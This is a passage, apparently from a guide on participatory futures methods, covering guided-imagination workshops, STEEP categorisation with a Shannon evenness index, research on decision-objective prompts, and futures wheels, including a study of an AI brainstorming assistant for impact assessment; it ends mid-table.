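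Boulding put Polak's ideas into practice. In *Imagining a Nonviolent World*, she recalls realising in the late 1970s that peace activists, herself included, had no idea how a world without armies would function. She and Warren Ziegler, another futurist, developed a workshop in which people imagined a world at peace thirty years ahead. Participants explored how things worked there, "remembered" how it had come about, and then committed themselves to some action in the present.

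Mary Lee Morrison, a peace educator who worked from Boulding's notes and her copy of Ziegler's exercises, later adapted the format to climate change. Her handbook for facilitators, *Imaging a Fossil Free Future* (Morrison, 2012), gives the whole procedure. Participants write down three or four hopes for 2042. They relive a pleasant memory in detail, including its smells and sounds, to practise picturing something specific. They then close their eyes and imagine walking through a gap in a great hedge into 2042, where they look at what people eat, how they handle conflicts and what children and old people do. Everyone makes notes and then a drawing. In small groups, each person has about ten minutes to describe what they saw, using the present tense for 2042 and the past tense for 2012. The history leading to 2042 starts with "last year", 2041, and moves backwards.

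Morrison (2013), in an article also called *Imaging a Fossil Free Future*, explains that thirty years is long enough for substantial change and short enough for many participants to live to see it. She prefers workshops that last a whole weekend, because more time makes it easier to overcome disbelief and cynicism.

Morrison also tells participants before they set out that the world of 2042 has responded to climate change and moved beyond economic growth, so they invent the details of an outcome she has already chosen. This is sensible for activists who share the goal, but it is a serious restriction if the organisers want to see how many different futures people can imagine.

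### A script for the river town

In the invented town's workshop, residents have about twelve minutes to imagine travelling from 2027 to 2040. A facilitator reads these lines slowly and pauses for half a minute after each question.

| Spoken line | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Sit comfortably. Close your eyes, or look at the floor if you'd rather." | People settle. Some won't close their eyes among strangers, and they should be able to take part anyway. |
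| "Think of a kitchen you knew as a child. What is on the stove? Who is talking?" | Everyone practises seeing details, on a subject they already know. |
| "Now walk across the footbridge. On the other bank it is Tuesday, 13 March 2040." | The bridge marks a border, as Boulding's hedge did. On an ordinary Tuesday nobody expects an opening ceremony. |
| "What your table wished for has happened. Don't worry yet about how." | Objections wait until later. |
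| "It is seven in the morning. Someone in your building needs help getting up. Who comes, and what do they do first?" | Care enters as something a person does. "Who comes" leaves room for a daughter, a paid carer, a neighbour or a machine. |
| "You go out. How do you get there, and who pays for it?" | Transport and money are easy to leave out of a pleasant picture. |
| "In the afternoon something goes wrong. Who sorts it out?" | Without a problem, the day soon resembles an advertisement. |
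| "Pick up one thing that didn't exist in 2027. Look at it closely." | Everyone has at least one object to write about, even if the rest was a blur. |
| "Open your eyes, but stay in 2040. Write or draw for ten minutes. Please don't talk yet." | The organisers get 24 separate records before neighbours can influence each other. |
| "What happened last year that made this Tuesday possible? And before that?" | The history begins at the far end. |

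The script never mentions anyone's age. A participant aged 84 would be 97 on that Tuesday in 2040, and she may prefer to imagine herself there as a visitor.

Two invented notes show the range the facilitators can expect. One resident writes, "A robot brings the coffee. Everything is clean and everyone is smiling." Another, at a table on families, writes, "The student from the top floor comes at ten past seven and does Dad's support stockings. He gets 90 euros off his rent. Today he has an exam, so Mrs Aydin does it, badly."

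The second resident works back from the stockings and decides that the housing association began the discount in 2036, after failing for two years to let its top-floor flats in buildings without lifts. In the afternoon, the group adds this to the table's strip of years, which it fills in from the right-hand end. The robot in the other note has no owner, price or supplier, so the note's author will need help to work out a history for it.

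Starting from an imagined 2040 keeps participants from merely extending present trends. But people can find causes for any outcome they start from, however unlikely, and picturing an event tends to make it seem more likely. The facilitators therefore don't ask participants for probabilities on the same day.

### What participants produced

Boulding's fullest account of a single workshop, first published in 1999, describes a day with prisoners at Norfolk, Massachusetts. She asked them to imagine the world only ten years ahead, in 2010, to make the exercise less daunting. The men listed their hopes, drew what they had imagined, and worked in groups of four or five on the institutions needed to sustain such a world. Each group then performed a short pantomime of life in that future.

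The drawings showed open countryside, lakes, farmland, houses and often a church. There were many sources of light, including candles and lighthouses, and hardly any cars. One picture showed a prison opening up and changing into something else. Two showed bombs falling on a city, with the caption "THIS MUST NOT HAPPEN!"

The prisoners dated the events they remembered. The United States elected its first woman president in 2000, the United Nations became an Earth Survival Organization in 2002, and public transport replaced private cars in 2007. None of this happened. They also remembered more and more citizens joining the internet, which did happen, though they had expected it to bring cooperation and peace. Most entries are successes, and hardly anyone in the story resists. The list seldom shows how one event led to another, so it works better as a set of dated wishes than as an account of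 causes.

The men's most common commitments for the present were to inner peace and personal development, followed by helping others and speaking up. Boulding was impressed that people with so little freedom could plan any action at all. Her article doesn't report the number of participants or what became of the commitments.

Boulding was also struck by how familiar the drawings were. The pictures she had collected from activists, church groups, diplomats, soldiers and scholars too suggested a bright, clean, green world with a joyful local community. In *Why Imagine The Future?* she takes this recurrence, which she also finds in ancient utopias, as a reason for confidence in the process. But it is a problem for anyone who wants varied scenarios, because if soldiers and prisoners both imagine sunlight and smiling people, a council can learn little from asking a second group.

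However, the abstract of Boulding's own 1988 paper, *Image and action in peace building*, describes three groups with widely different backgrounds and reports that their imagery varied with background. Both observations could be true if the general setting is shared and the details differ. In that case, organisers should keep the individual notes, because a group poster built on common themes will mostly preserve shared features such as sunlight.

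### Where the pictures come from

Boulding thought the recurring images came from something deep in human beings. A study of Hungarian students supports a less flattering explanation, at least for futures involving artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. For *Envisioning AI futures* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in information technology. They interviewed half the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

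Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very negative and a positive future, 50 to 100 years ahead, whether or not they thought it likely. They asked separately what the students expected, which let Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what people can picture from what they believe will happen. Vicsek and Pinter also compared what students said about their own imagination with how fully they had described each future.

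Students easily described negative futures, often by referring to science fiction. They named *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and about a third mentioned a film and relied on the interviewer to know it. One answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it.

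Most of the positive futures were short and vague. Few students could name a hopeful film. Many imagined machines that do the housework, and one started from robot vacuum cleaners. Similarly, Jungk's passers-by in Vienna had asked for washing machines. The second group of students drew more on their own use of AI, but their futures were often much like the present with better appliances.

Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories, since films provide plots and characters for disaster but almost none for a good society. Although the students imagined vivid dystopias, most thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they gave the worst outcomes a low probability.

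The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. It didn't vary what the students had watched, so it shows that they use films to describe bad futures, but not that films make good ones hard to imagine. Good futures may instead be harder to imagine because a decent town needs many things to work at once, while one failure is enough for a disaster. The sample was also small and educated, and each student answered alone, without a warm-up or time to write. The interviews record what people say when asked directly, which is the situation guided imagination is meant to improve.

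Vicsek and Pinter's suggested remedy is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that lead there. Boulding's groups did much the same. The exercise Vicsek and Pinter cite as producing rich visions was done with AI experts, so it doesn't show whether backcasting would have helped their students.

### Remedies for borrowed futures

Almost everything known about the remedies comes from the people who used them.

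One remedy is to assign each group a type of future. SCRIPTS reports that this led to three quite different scenarios at the Berlin workshop of May 2026. The dystopia began in the waiting room of a robot doctor and ended at an Olympic opening ceremony without athletes, where the audience watched giant screens because Berlin had again failed to win the Games. In the mixed scenario, some children learned with a public AI while wealthier parents paid for a better one. In the utopia, AI freed teachers for debate and ethics, and the city built a skate park in record time because technology had done away with bureaucracy.

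Isabella Hermann, who coached the utopian group, had expected little. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (2026), she writes that positive visions in her earlier workshops had often been clichés, such as flying cars and household robots. Others had rested on the belief that well-informed people automatically decide well. This time her five participants first listed the uses of AI they would welcome, including fairer health care and assistants to help people deal with public offices. Then they invented a teenager called Kai and went through a typical day in his life on a flipchart. They had one hour for this. Everyone was enthusiastic, and one man told her he had never thought so positively about the future.

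Hermann's account is useful because she began as a sceptic and says what had gone wrong before. But it is one coach's report on one group, and the Berlin workshop differed from her earlier ones in several ways, including who took part. Some of the Berlin participants had read many science fiction novels and two had written some, so they had more stories to draw on than the Budapest students. The organisers also gave every group an assignment. The three scenarios differed because the assignments did, and we can't tell whether groups without assignments would have written more similar ones.

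The published texts from the workshop need similar care as evidence of lay imagination, because not all of them are by lay participants. According to SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026), a news item on the results, each of the three coaches, all professional authors, wrote a text of their own afterwards.

A facilitator can also give participants a piece of fiction and ask them to challenge the future it describes. In *Beyond ‘The Circle’*, Krishna and Ianniello (2026) gave six volunteers, four of them from education, excerpts from Dave Eggers's novel about digital surveillance and corporate power. The volunteers worked alone online for about two hours, comparing the novel with the present and then writing short stories, poems or provocations that took a different direction. Krishna and Ianniello chose a dystopia because they thought stories that celebrate technology make people less critical.

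The themes they found in the responses include care, empathy, shared agency between people and machines, and a return to privacy. These themes are values rather than events, and they reverse the problems in the novel, much as a future workshop reverses a complaint. They present their work as a proof of concept and say that the method suits early reflection better than concrete recommendations. Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026), in *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, have longer experience with fiction, from projects that bring together professional authors and subject experts, but they state that they are not assessing whether their approach is effective.

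In *Visioning and societal transformation*, a guide from Utrecht University, Vervoort, van Haasbergen and Beaudoin (2025) advise organisers to find out which stories about a subject already dominate, because a new vision may otherwise only repeat them. They also recommend separate activities for "what do we want?" and "what could happen?". This advice rests on experience and a reading of the literature, but it is easy to follow. In the invented town, residents put a cross beside anything in their own notes that they remember from a film, an advertisement or the news. They mark the smiling robot but not the stockings. Marked ideas stay in the discussion, but the cross prompts the group to ask who owns the robot.

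Pictures are the remedy with the best evidence, though much of it is discouraging. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum, in eight groups, had half an hour to imagine future cities with digital displays. Participants wrote down their own ideas for about five minutes, and then a facilitator showed them an AI-generated picture made in advance. After each round of discussion, the facilitator turned what the group had said into instructions for a new picture, two to four times in all. The researchers compared recordings of the discussions with the worksheets, instructions and pictures.

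In one group, three of the five participants wanted displays that would help people after a disaster, for instance by showing news of missing people. The facilitator included this in the instructions for the picture, but the picture mainly showed roads that guided traffic, which was another participant's idea. The group then discussed lanes and road markings, though it had never decided to drop the disaster idea. Someone asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" and made no further recorded contribution.

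Across the groups, discussion shifted towards what the city would look like. Participants spent less time on who would use the displays, what information the displays would give and how to maintain them. Ideas involving sound tended to drop out, though one group kept its musical trees because the picture showed notes in the air.

The pictures helped one group see how its ideas would look together. The group had proposed displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails, but disliked seeing them all in a single street. One participant called the scene too artificial, and another said they wouldn't want to go there. The group then discussed how people who like technology and people who prefer greenery could live in the same city.

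Kubota and colleagues had no groups without pictures, so they can't separate the effect of the images from that of the facilitators, who were also researchers on the project. They cite one experiment in which people using AI-generated images became more fixed on existing examples and had fewer original ideas, and another study in which people rated such images as more inspiring and enjoyable than an ordinary image search. Both results can be right, so participants' enthusiasm isn't a reliable measure of how varied their ideas are.

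Boulding's participants, by contrast, imagined the scene first and then made the pictures themselves. People who draw don't have to write instructions for a machine, and others are likely to ask about a clumsy drawing. The workshop in the invented town therefore uses no AI-generated images until all 24 residents have written their notes and told their tables about them. If a table then asks for an image, a librarian reads the notes aloud beside it, and the group says what is missing before anyone requests a second one.

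## Sorting ideas into STEEP categories

By the end of the first Saturday, the river town group has 24 notes about a Tuesday in 2040 and six strips of paper with dated events. Most concern families, neighbours and carers, as expected in a workshop on old age. But the care available in 2040 will also depend on wages, floods and what the national parliament does about care insurance. At this point facilitators use STEEP, a checklist of social, technological, economic, environmental and political factors, to show the group which kinds of cause it has neglected.

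### A checklist for managers

The checklist goes back to Francis Aguilar, a professor at Harvard Business School, whose 1967 book *Scanning the Business Environment* divided the world outside a firm into economic, technical, political and social sectors. RapidBI, a business training site, gives his mnemonic as ETPS but adds that the history of the later acronyms is hard to establish. According to Young (2023), in *pestel and scanning*, Aguilar also drew scanning as a circuit with a feedback loop, so repeating the scan seems to have been part of the idea from the start.

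Later users added letters. Global Advisors (2026), a consultancy, explains that legal factors were added as firms faced more regulation, and environmental ones as sustainability became central to business planning. Aguilar had used "environment" to mean everything outside the firm, but in STEEP it means the natural world. PESTEL and PESTLE both add legal factors to the five in STEEP, and STEEPLE adds legal and ethical ones. DESTEP has a separate heading for demography, which would suit a workshop on old age. The river town uses only the five STEEP headings because dividing sixty or so cards among seven would leave few under each.

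Specialists need such a list too. Harris (2025), in *Environmental Scanning*, writes from experience that they often design programmes without a broad understanding of the political, economic and social conditions around them.

### Sixty cards

On the morning of the second Saturday, the residents go through their notes and strips and write down whatever would have to change, or might change by itself, before 2040. They write 62 cards, with one cause on each. The facilitators hang up the five headings only after the residents have finished writing, and the residents sort the cards themselves.

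Some cards fit several categories. "No bus after six" is social because the lack of a bus makes people lonely, economic because the bus company stopped the service for losing money, and political because the council could pay for it. The facilitators' rule is to sort by cause rather than by who is affected, since nearly everything in a workshop on care affects somebody's family. If a group still can't agree after a minute, it chooses one heading and writes the initial of the other in the corner of the card. Two cards, "Mum is ashamed to ask" and "I can't imagine being old", fit nowhere and go on a sheet marked "Other", leaving 60 in the STEEP categories.

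| Category | One of the cards | First round | Added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | "The grandchildren live two hours away" | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Technological | "The floor notices when Dad falls" | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Economic | "Carers can't afford to rent here" | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Environmental | "The river gets into the care home" | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Political | "Care insurance pays relatives a wage" | 6 | 5 | 11 |
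| All | | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Half the cards are social and only three are environmental, so the group returns to the three categories with the fewest cards, one at a time, aiming for at least four new cards in each. It writes four economic, six environmental and five political ones. One of the new environmental cards, "Three weeks over 35 degrees on the top floor", matters to the student with the rent discount and to everyone he was supposed to help.

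### Measuring evenness

To compare the two rounds, or to set the residents' list beside one from experts or a language model, organisers can use the Shannon index, a measure from information theory:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of cards in one category, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum of the products over all categories. An empty category adds nothing. H is largest when every category has the same share, and it then equals ln k, where k is the number of categories. Dividing H by ln k gives a normalised index that runs from 0, when all the cards are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly.

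In the first round, 30 of the 60 cards are social, a share of 0.5, and they contribute 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347. The technological cards contribute 0.322, the economic ones 0.285, the environmental ones 0.150 and the political ones 0.230. The sum, H, is about 1.33, and dividing it by ln 5 (1.609) gives a normalised index of 0.83. For the 75 cards after the second round, H is about 1.50 and the index rises to 0.93.

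This may not be progress, because the index is easy to raise without any new ideas. If the facilitators threw away 18 of the 30 social cards, the index for the first round would go from 0.83 to 0.94, higher than the second round reached by adding 15 cards. If they moved six doubtful cards from social to economic, it would reach 0.88. The index also depends on the checklist. Under PESTEL, the same 60 cards would score 0.74 if none were filed as legal. To compare groups, the organisers should therefore fix the categories in advance and have two people sort the cards independently. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, did this with 197 solutions to a problem at work, and the two sorters disagreed on only six.

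The index also gives every card the same weight. Six environmental cards that all read "climate change" would raise it as much as the six the residents wrote, and a card with a worked-out cause counts no more than one with only the words "more technology". So someone has to read the cards, and the index should be reported with a count of distinct ideas.

There is no reason to think that care in 2040 depends equally on all five STEEP categories. A perfectly even spread of ideas (a score of 1) would be suspicious, and a category with few ideas may have few because it matters less. The facilitators use the count to decide which categories to ask about again, but they don't tell the residents to even it out.

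### Do category prompts help?

In *Generating Objectives*, participants in three studies omitted nearly half of the aims that they later recognised as relevant to their own decisions, and thought the omitted aims were almost as important as those they had listed. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, similarly found that decision makers identified fewer than half of their options.

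The closest tests of category prompts are three experiments with American business students by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. They asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster, then showed them 36 possible aims. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation for what they had missed, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. Bond and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier data and reported that people listed more aims than expected in their strongest category and fewer in their weakest. That is poor evidence of narrow thinking, because the researchers ranked each person's categories after counting the aims in them. Even random listing would then produce a gap, which could be large with so few aims per person.

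In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 aims for their dissertation topic. After seeing five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more. They rated the additions nearly as important as the originals (7.3 and 7.7 out of 9). But all the students saw the headings, so trying a second time may have helped more than the headings did.

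In the second experiment, 158 students choosing a business school had only one attempt at listing their aims. They started with a blank page, headings or four examples. Those with headings listed 12.7 aims and those with a blank page listed 9.2. But when shown the full list of 28 aims, both groups recognised an average of 7.9 that they had missed. The headings had made people more specific without making their lists more complete. Students who started with the examples did worse, missing 10.8.

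In the third experiment, 295 students listed their aims in choosing an internship and could then add to the list. Before adding to it, all but one group read that people usually list fewer than half of their important aims.

| What the students were asked to add | Aims added on average |
|---|---|
| Anything missed, without being told that people miss half | 0.55 |
| Any more they could think of | 2.77 |
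| At least three | 3.08 |
| Any more, under four headings | 3.56 |
| At least six | 3.90 |
| At least nine | 4.87 |

Telling people that their list was probably incomplete made the largest difference. The headings added a little more, but the gain was small enough to be chance. So the river town's facilitators tell residents how much people usually miss and give them a target, which costs nothing.

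*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) describes a study closer to a town workshop. Its 71 participants each had a stake in one of five decisions about regional wastewater systems in Switzerland, and answered online. Unaided, they stated an average of 3.3 aims in 2.9 categories. Category headings didn't help substantially. Only a ready-made list of aims did, raising the average to 12 aims in 5.3 categories. But ticking an item on a list is much easier than thinking of it, and in a workshop on 2040 the planners would have to write the list, so the residents' ideas would resemble the planners'.

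Another line of research uses aims as prompts for solutions. According to Butler and colleagues, Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth found in 1980 that people produced more solutions when they saw the aims one at a time than when they saw them all together. Butler and Scherer (1997), in *The Effects of Elicitation Aids, Knowledge, and Problem Content*, repeated the result with a case of sexual harassment at work. In a second case, about employees' pay, people who saw one aim at a time found more good options than people who saw none. Knowledge of the subject strongly affected both the number and quality of solutions, and the prompts improved the quality of experts' solutions more than that of novices'. This suggests that a heading won't make up for what residents don't know. The word "environmental" can remind people of a flood they have seen, but they would need other information to estimate how often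 the river will flood in 2040.

In the 2003 experiment, 120 undergraduates read about a young lawyer whose boss gave her worse work after she turned him down. She wanted to end the harassment and stay on good terms with the firm. Students who saw these aims one after the other produced more solutions, more kinds of solution and more that met both aims than students who saw the two together or neither. Students who saw them together gave fewer solutions that served one aim at the expense of the other. Without these prompts, students who enjoyed hard thinking covered more kinds of solution (a correlation of 0.52). With prompts, the relationship was weak or absent. If this holds outside universities, prompts would most help the participants who contribute least without them.

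Splitting a brainstorming question into parts has the largest effects. *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* reports two experiments, one with business students and one with senior executives, who typed their ideas into a shared system. Groups given a problem in three parts, one after another, produced 60% more ideas than groups given the whole problem at once. The paper partly attributed this gain to time pressure. Dennis, Aronson and colleagues (1999), in *Structuring Time and Task in Electronic Brainstorming*, then varied time and task separately, with groups working for either one 30-minute period or three 10-minute periods. Splitting the task produced 40% more ideas, but splitting the time made no difference. They think splitting the task spread people's attention more evenly over the problem.

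More ideas aren't necessarily better ones, but *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014) found that ideas from narrow questions were also more creative than ideas from broad ones. None of these experiments used STEEP or asked about the future of a town. Most used headings or questions written for the problem at hand. A STEEP heading such as "economic" may mean less to a man whose wife has dementia than "personal costs" does to a student choosing a school.

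### Whose boxes?

The most serious objection to STEEP is that its categories reflect the planners' view. STEEP sorts the forces acting on an organisation from outside, but residents are involved in their own parents' care. In the critique phase they made their own headings, such as "Families on their own" and "Carers come and go". "Families on their own" got the most dots, yet under STEEP it would be absorbed into "social" along with loneliness and the grandchildren. The town therefore keeps the residents' headings on the wall and marks the STEEP category with a coloured spot on each card. Both sets of headings remain usable, but the group uses the spots to look for gaps, so the planners' view still dominates at that step.

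Sorting also separates causes that are linked across categories. A flooded ground floor is environmental, but the home stands by the river because the land was cheap, and its residents can't move because no other home has room. *STEEP Systems Modelling* argues that the five systems interact and can't be dealt with separately. In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026), experts spent two days on the future of the semiconductor industry, partly using STEEPLE, and described tightly linked problems, such as national self-sufficiency getting in the way of environmental goals. So a checklist needn't stop a group from seeing connections, at least when the group is made up of experts who have two days to work. In the river town, residents put the cards back on the strips of years after sorting and draw lines between related cards.

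The complaint that sorting favours whatever fits a label is harder to answer. The card "Mum is ashamed to ask" may explain more about who gets help in 2040 than any of the twelve technological cards, yet it sits on the sheet marked "Other" and doesn't enter the index. Bond and colleagues gave their students an "other" heading too. The sheet keeps such cards from being lost only if a facilitator reads it aloud before the group moves on.

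### Sorting before or after free imagination

Some organisers give participants the categories before they start writing. In the European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a workshop template, each participant writes one or two consequences of a change for every STEEP category. With 24 residents, that would produce 120 to 240 cards in about ten minutes. The normalised index would be close to 1 whatever the residents thought, so the count would no longer show what they had neglected.

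The experiments on splitting a question support starting with the categories, since their groups worked on the parts from the beginning. Bond and colleagues recommend the opposite, that each person first list as much as possible alone, then try again with categories, and only then talk to the others. Their results favour a second attempt more clearly than the categories. Scenario writing gives another reason to introduce the categories later, because a resident who has just read "technological" and "political" on the wall is less likely to picture a student struggling with Dad's support stockings.

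The river town uses both findings, with free imagination on the first Saturday and the categories with few ideas, one at a time, on the second. If a workshop lasts only two hours and has no room for another round, headings at the start are probably better than none. Replacing the labels with questions also helps. *Evoking Information in Probability Assessment* found that questions drew out more and better information than no prompt when people were judging probabilities. For "environmental", the facilitators ask, "What happens to your building in a very hot July?" For "economic", they ask, "Who can no longer afford what?"

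## Mapping consequences with a futures wheel

The river town's residents now have 75 cards about things that might shape care in 2040, but they have written little about what would follow from any of them. A futures wheel is a diagram for working out these consequences. A group writes one change in the middle of a large sheet of paper and asks, "If this happens, what happens next?" The answers form a ring around the change. The group asks the same question about each answer to make a second ring, then repeats the step for a third. Finally, it checks the sheet for themes, contradictions and chains that lead back to an earlier entry.

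Jerome Glenn, an American futurist, invented the wheel as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) writes that he devised it in 1971 and that it first appeared in print in the spring of 1972, which probably explains why some sources give the earlier date and others the later. It spread through workshops for teachers at the University of Massachusetts, and consultants soon took it up.

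Originally, groups using the wheel asked only what necessarily goes with a change, since nobody can be certain about causes. Facilitators now ask for consequences. Glenn accepts this because he thinks the wheel is meant to help people think rather than establish the truth.

### The care home closes

The starting point at the centre of the wheel largely determines how the exercise goes. *Reinventing the Wheel* (Epp, Moesgen et al., 2022), which adapts the method for design teams, recommends one narrow enough for people to think of direct consequences easily, but broad enough to have wider ones. "Old-age care gets worse" is too vague for anyone to say what happens next, while "the care home's lift breaks" is too narrow because the problem would be over in a week.

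In the invented town, the central event is "The town's only care home closes", which grew out of the flood card. The facilitators add "in 2031, with six months' notice", because an overnight closure caused by a flood would have different consequences.

All 24 residents agree on four entries for the first ring:

- "Eighty people have to move to homes in other towns"
- "Families look after more people at home"
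- "Sixty care workers need new jobs"
- "The building by the river stands empty"

They then form four groups of six, and each group takes one entry. It adds three consequences, and then two more for each of those. The finished wheel has 4 + 12 + 24 = 40 entries. The group that took the eighty people who have to move produces this branch:

| Second ring | Why the group expects it | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
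| "Relatives visit less often" | The nearest home with room is 40 minutes away, and the last bus leaves at six | "Nobody notices that Dad has stopped eating"; "Families share cars on Sundays" |
| "Homes in the next towns fill up" | Eighty people need a place within six months | "People there wait longer for a place"; "The hospital keeps patients who have nowhere to go" |
| "Some people become confused after the move" | Two members of the group have seen it in their own families | "Their new home needs another carer at night"; "Their families want them back in town" |

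The group argued about the last row. One woman had first written "Some die sooner because of the move", because her father died four months after his care home closed. A man asked whether her father might have died that winter anyway. Many people in care homes are near the end of their lives, so some of the eighty would die within months even if the home stayed open. The group couldn't say how many, so they replaced the entry with one about confusion, which two of them had seen.

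A good test for any link in the wheel is whether the second entry would also happen without the first. Glenn warns that a wheel can lead people to mistake correlations for causes.

A group can handle such disputes by writing everything down quickly and editing the wheel afterwards, or by discussing each entry first and adding it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal, whom Glenn quotes, called the second method the "rule of unanimity" and argued that without it groups reach conclusions "so speculative as to be of little worth".

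Requiring unanimity reduces variety, however, because one sceptic can block an unusual idea, and a confident sceptic will block more than a shy one. It also conflicts with the workshop's rule that everything matters. The town's facilitators therefore move a rejected entry to the margin, with the objection. The woman's entry stays there as a question that someone with access to records could look into: "Do people die sooner after a move, or would they have died anyway?"

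### Themes, conflicts and loops

In the European Commission's template, participants circle related entries from any ring, name the theme and discuss its importance. On the town's wheel, seven entries from three of the branches involve a journey, including the relatives' visits and the care workers' trips to new jobs. None of the four first-ring entries is about transport, so nobody would have found this theme by looking at those alone.

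Conflicting consequences can both be plausible, though they are easy to mistake for errors. The group on jobs has written "The home-care service finds staff at last", and the group on families has written "The home-care service turns people away". Glenn describes a similar case, a wheel that the futurist David Snyder made for the US National Security Agency about the rising cost of its software. It listed both "more control" and "less control". Glenn thinks this may be a strength, because it showed that managers could react to the same event in different ways. The town keeps both entries and writes between them, "How many of the sixty stay in home care, and how many of the eighty come home?"

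In Glenn's example of a loop, more highways lead to more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways. The town's loop begins with "Families look after more people at home". Some of the daughters and sons who do this are themselves professional carers, and they cut their working hours. The home-care service then turns people away, and the families of those turned away have to look after them. Listed separately, each of these consequences would look like a modest problem, but together they can keep getting worse without any further event.

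### Later versions

Glenn became dissatisfied with his method because it didn't always produce a wide enough range of consequences. Economists, for example, tended to list economic ones. His second version, which trainers have used since the late 1970s, requires the group to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture and the environment. A third version adds the change's history and present effects, which gives people who want to discuss how the change came about a place to do so.

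In their second workshop, Epp and colleagues divided the wheel into one sector for each STEEPLE category, but found that this pushed people into fixed, isolated categories and hampered the brainstorming. They went back to the plain wheel and tagged each note with every category that applied. After each round, the group checked which categories had few notes and looked for more consequences in those categories. The river town does the same with its coloured spots.

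Future Ripples is an adaptation of the futures wheel. Before the workshop, each participant looks for at least three trends or weak signals (early signs of a change that is not yet a trend). One participant brought a conversation with a teenage son about people not wanting children because of anxiety about the environment. The group then chooses a what-if question, called a "pebble", and maps its consequences, or "ripples", usually in about three rounds. At the end, participants vote for the best and worst consequences, place them on a graph by likelihood and size of impact, and discuss what to do about them. The whole process takes three to four hours.

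The team changed the name because working with the image of a wheel gave them an urge to complete the circles for their own sake. The quotas in the invented example create the same problem, since a group with one good idea still has to find a second.

In the last of the four workshops, a team of materials scientists asked what would happen if textiles could change shape and adapt to their surroundings. They first thought of clothes with a memory, and then that second-hand clothes might pass on private information about their previous owners. They would probably have missed this if they had listed only direct consequences.

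Epp and colleagues report that the method produced varied and plausible futures, but they tested it mostly on themselves. Their third workshop had no outside participants, and the fourth had three. They didn't compare it with another method. They also report that beginners found the method hard and kept asking for more precise instructions. The team member with the least experience of such methods struggled to contribute to the first workshop at all. This matters for lay groups, whose members are nearly always beginners.

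Organisers can also pass the consequences from one kind of participant to another. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, a 2026 study of devices for touching people at a distance, describes three linked Future Ripples workshops. Potential users went first, professionals from relevant fields then expanded on the users' consequences, and specialists in technology and perception built on both. This order keeps the experts from setting the range of consequences, as the town's late invitation to the nursing manager did.

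### The wheel with and without AI

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether an AI tool helps teams list the benefits and risks of a new system, and ways to reduce the risks. They used the futures wheel, which leads outward from one change to its effects on everyone, and empathy mapping, in which a team picks one person and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

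The researchers developed the tool in five workshops with 28 people. An early version posted its own idea every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version waited until the team asked for help, and could then give a hint, refine an idea, group the notes or look up real incidents involving similar systems.

Another 54 people took part in ten workshops to evaluate it, in teams of four to seven. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion. Two used the wheel, two used empathy mapping and two brainstormed freely, and one team in each pair had the AI tool. The other four teams discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, using either the wheel or empathy mapping, again with and without the tool. Each session lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored every entry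 for qualities such as plausibility and novelty. Participants reported how anxious, confident and in control they felt before and after the session.

For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more entries. Raters found these entries more plausible and more likely, but no more novel. The risks, for instance, scored 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, against 3.56 for teams without AI. Participants with the tool felt less anxious (1.77 out of 5, against 2.47) and more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03).

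For the kidney system, most ratings hardly changed, although the risks were more specific to the system and the remedies more effective. Those teams also produced more entries. Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase, but based on the counts in their results table, 138 and 98, it would be 41%.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or running out of time, and one participant said people became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure. They preferred using it to organise notes rather than to generate ideas. The risks people raised were more often about whole systems and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

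The study's main weakness is that only one team worked under each combination of subject, method and tool, so an unusually good team could account for much of the difference between combinations. The tool also ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Far stronger models have appeared since, and the weak result for kidneys may no longer hold. Because the participants all had university degrees, the study can't compare lay people with experts, unlike another experiment with the wheel.

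The risk ratings are more useful for a workshop than the AI comparison because they show how well the wheel worked at each ring.

| Source of the risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Specific to this system (1–3) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: first ring | 3.69 | 1.91 | 3.40 |
| Chatbot: second ring | 3.55 | 1.81 | 3.44 |
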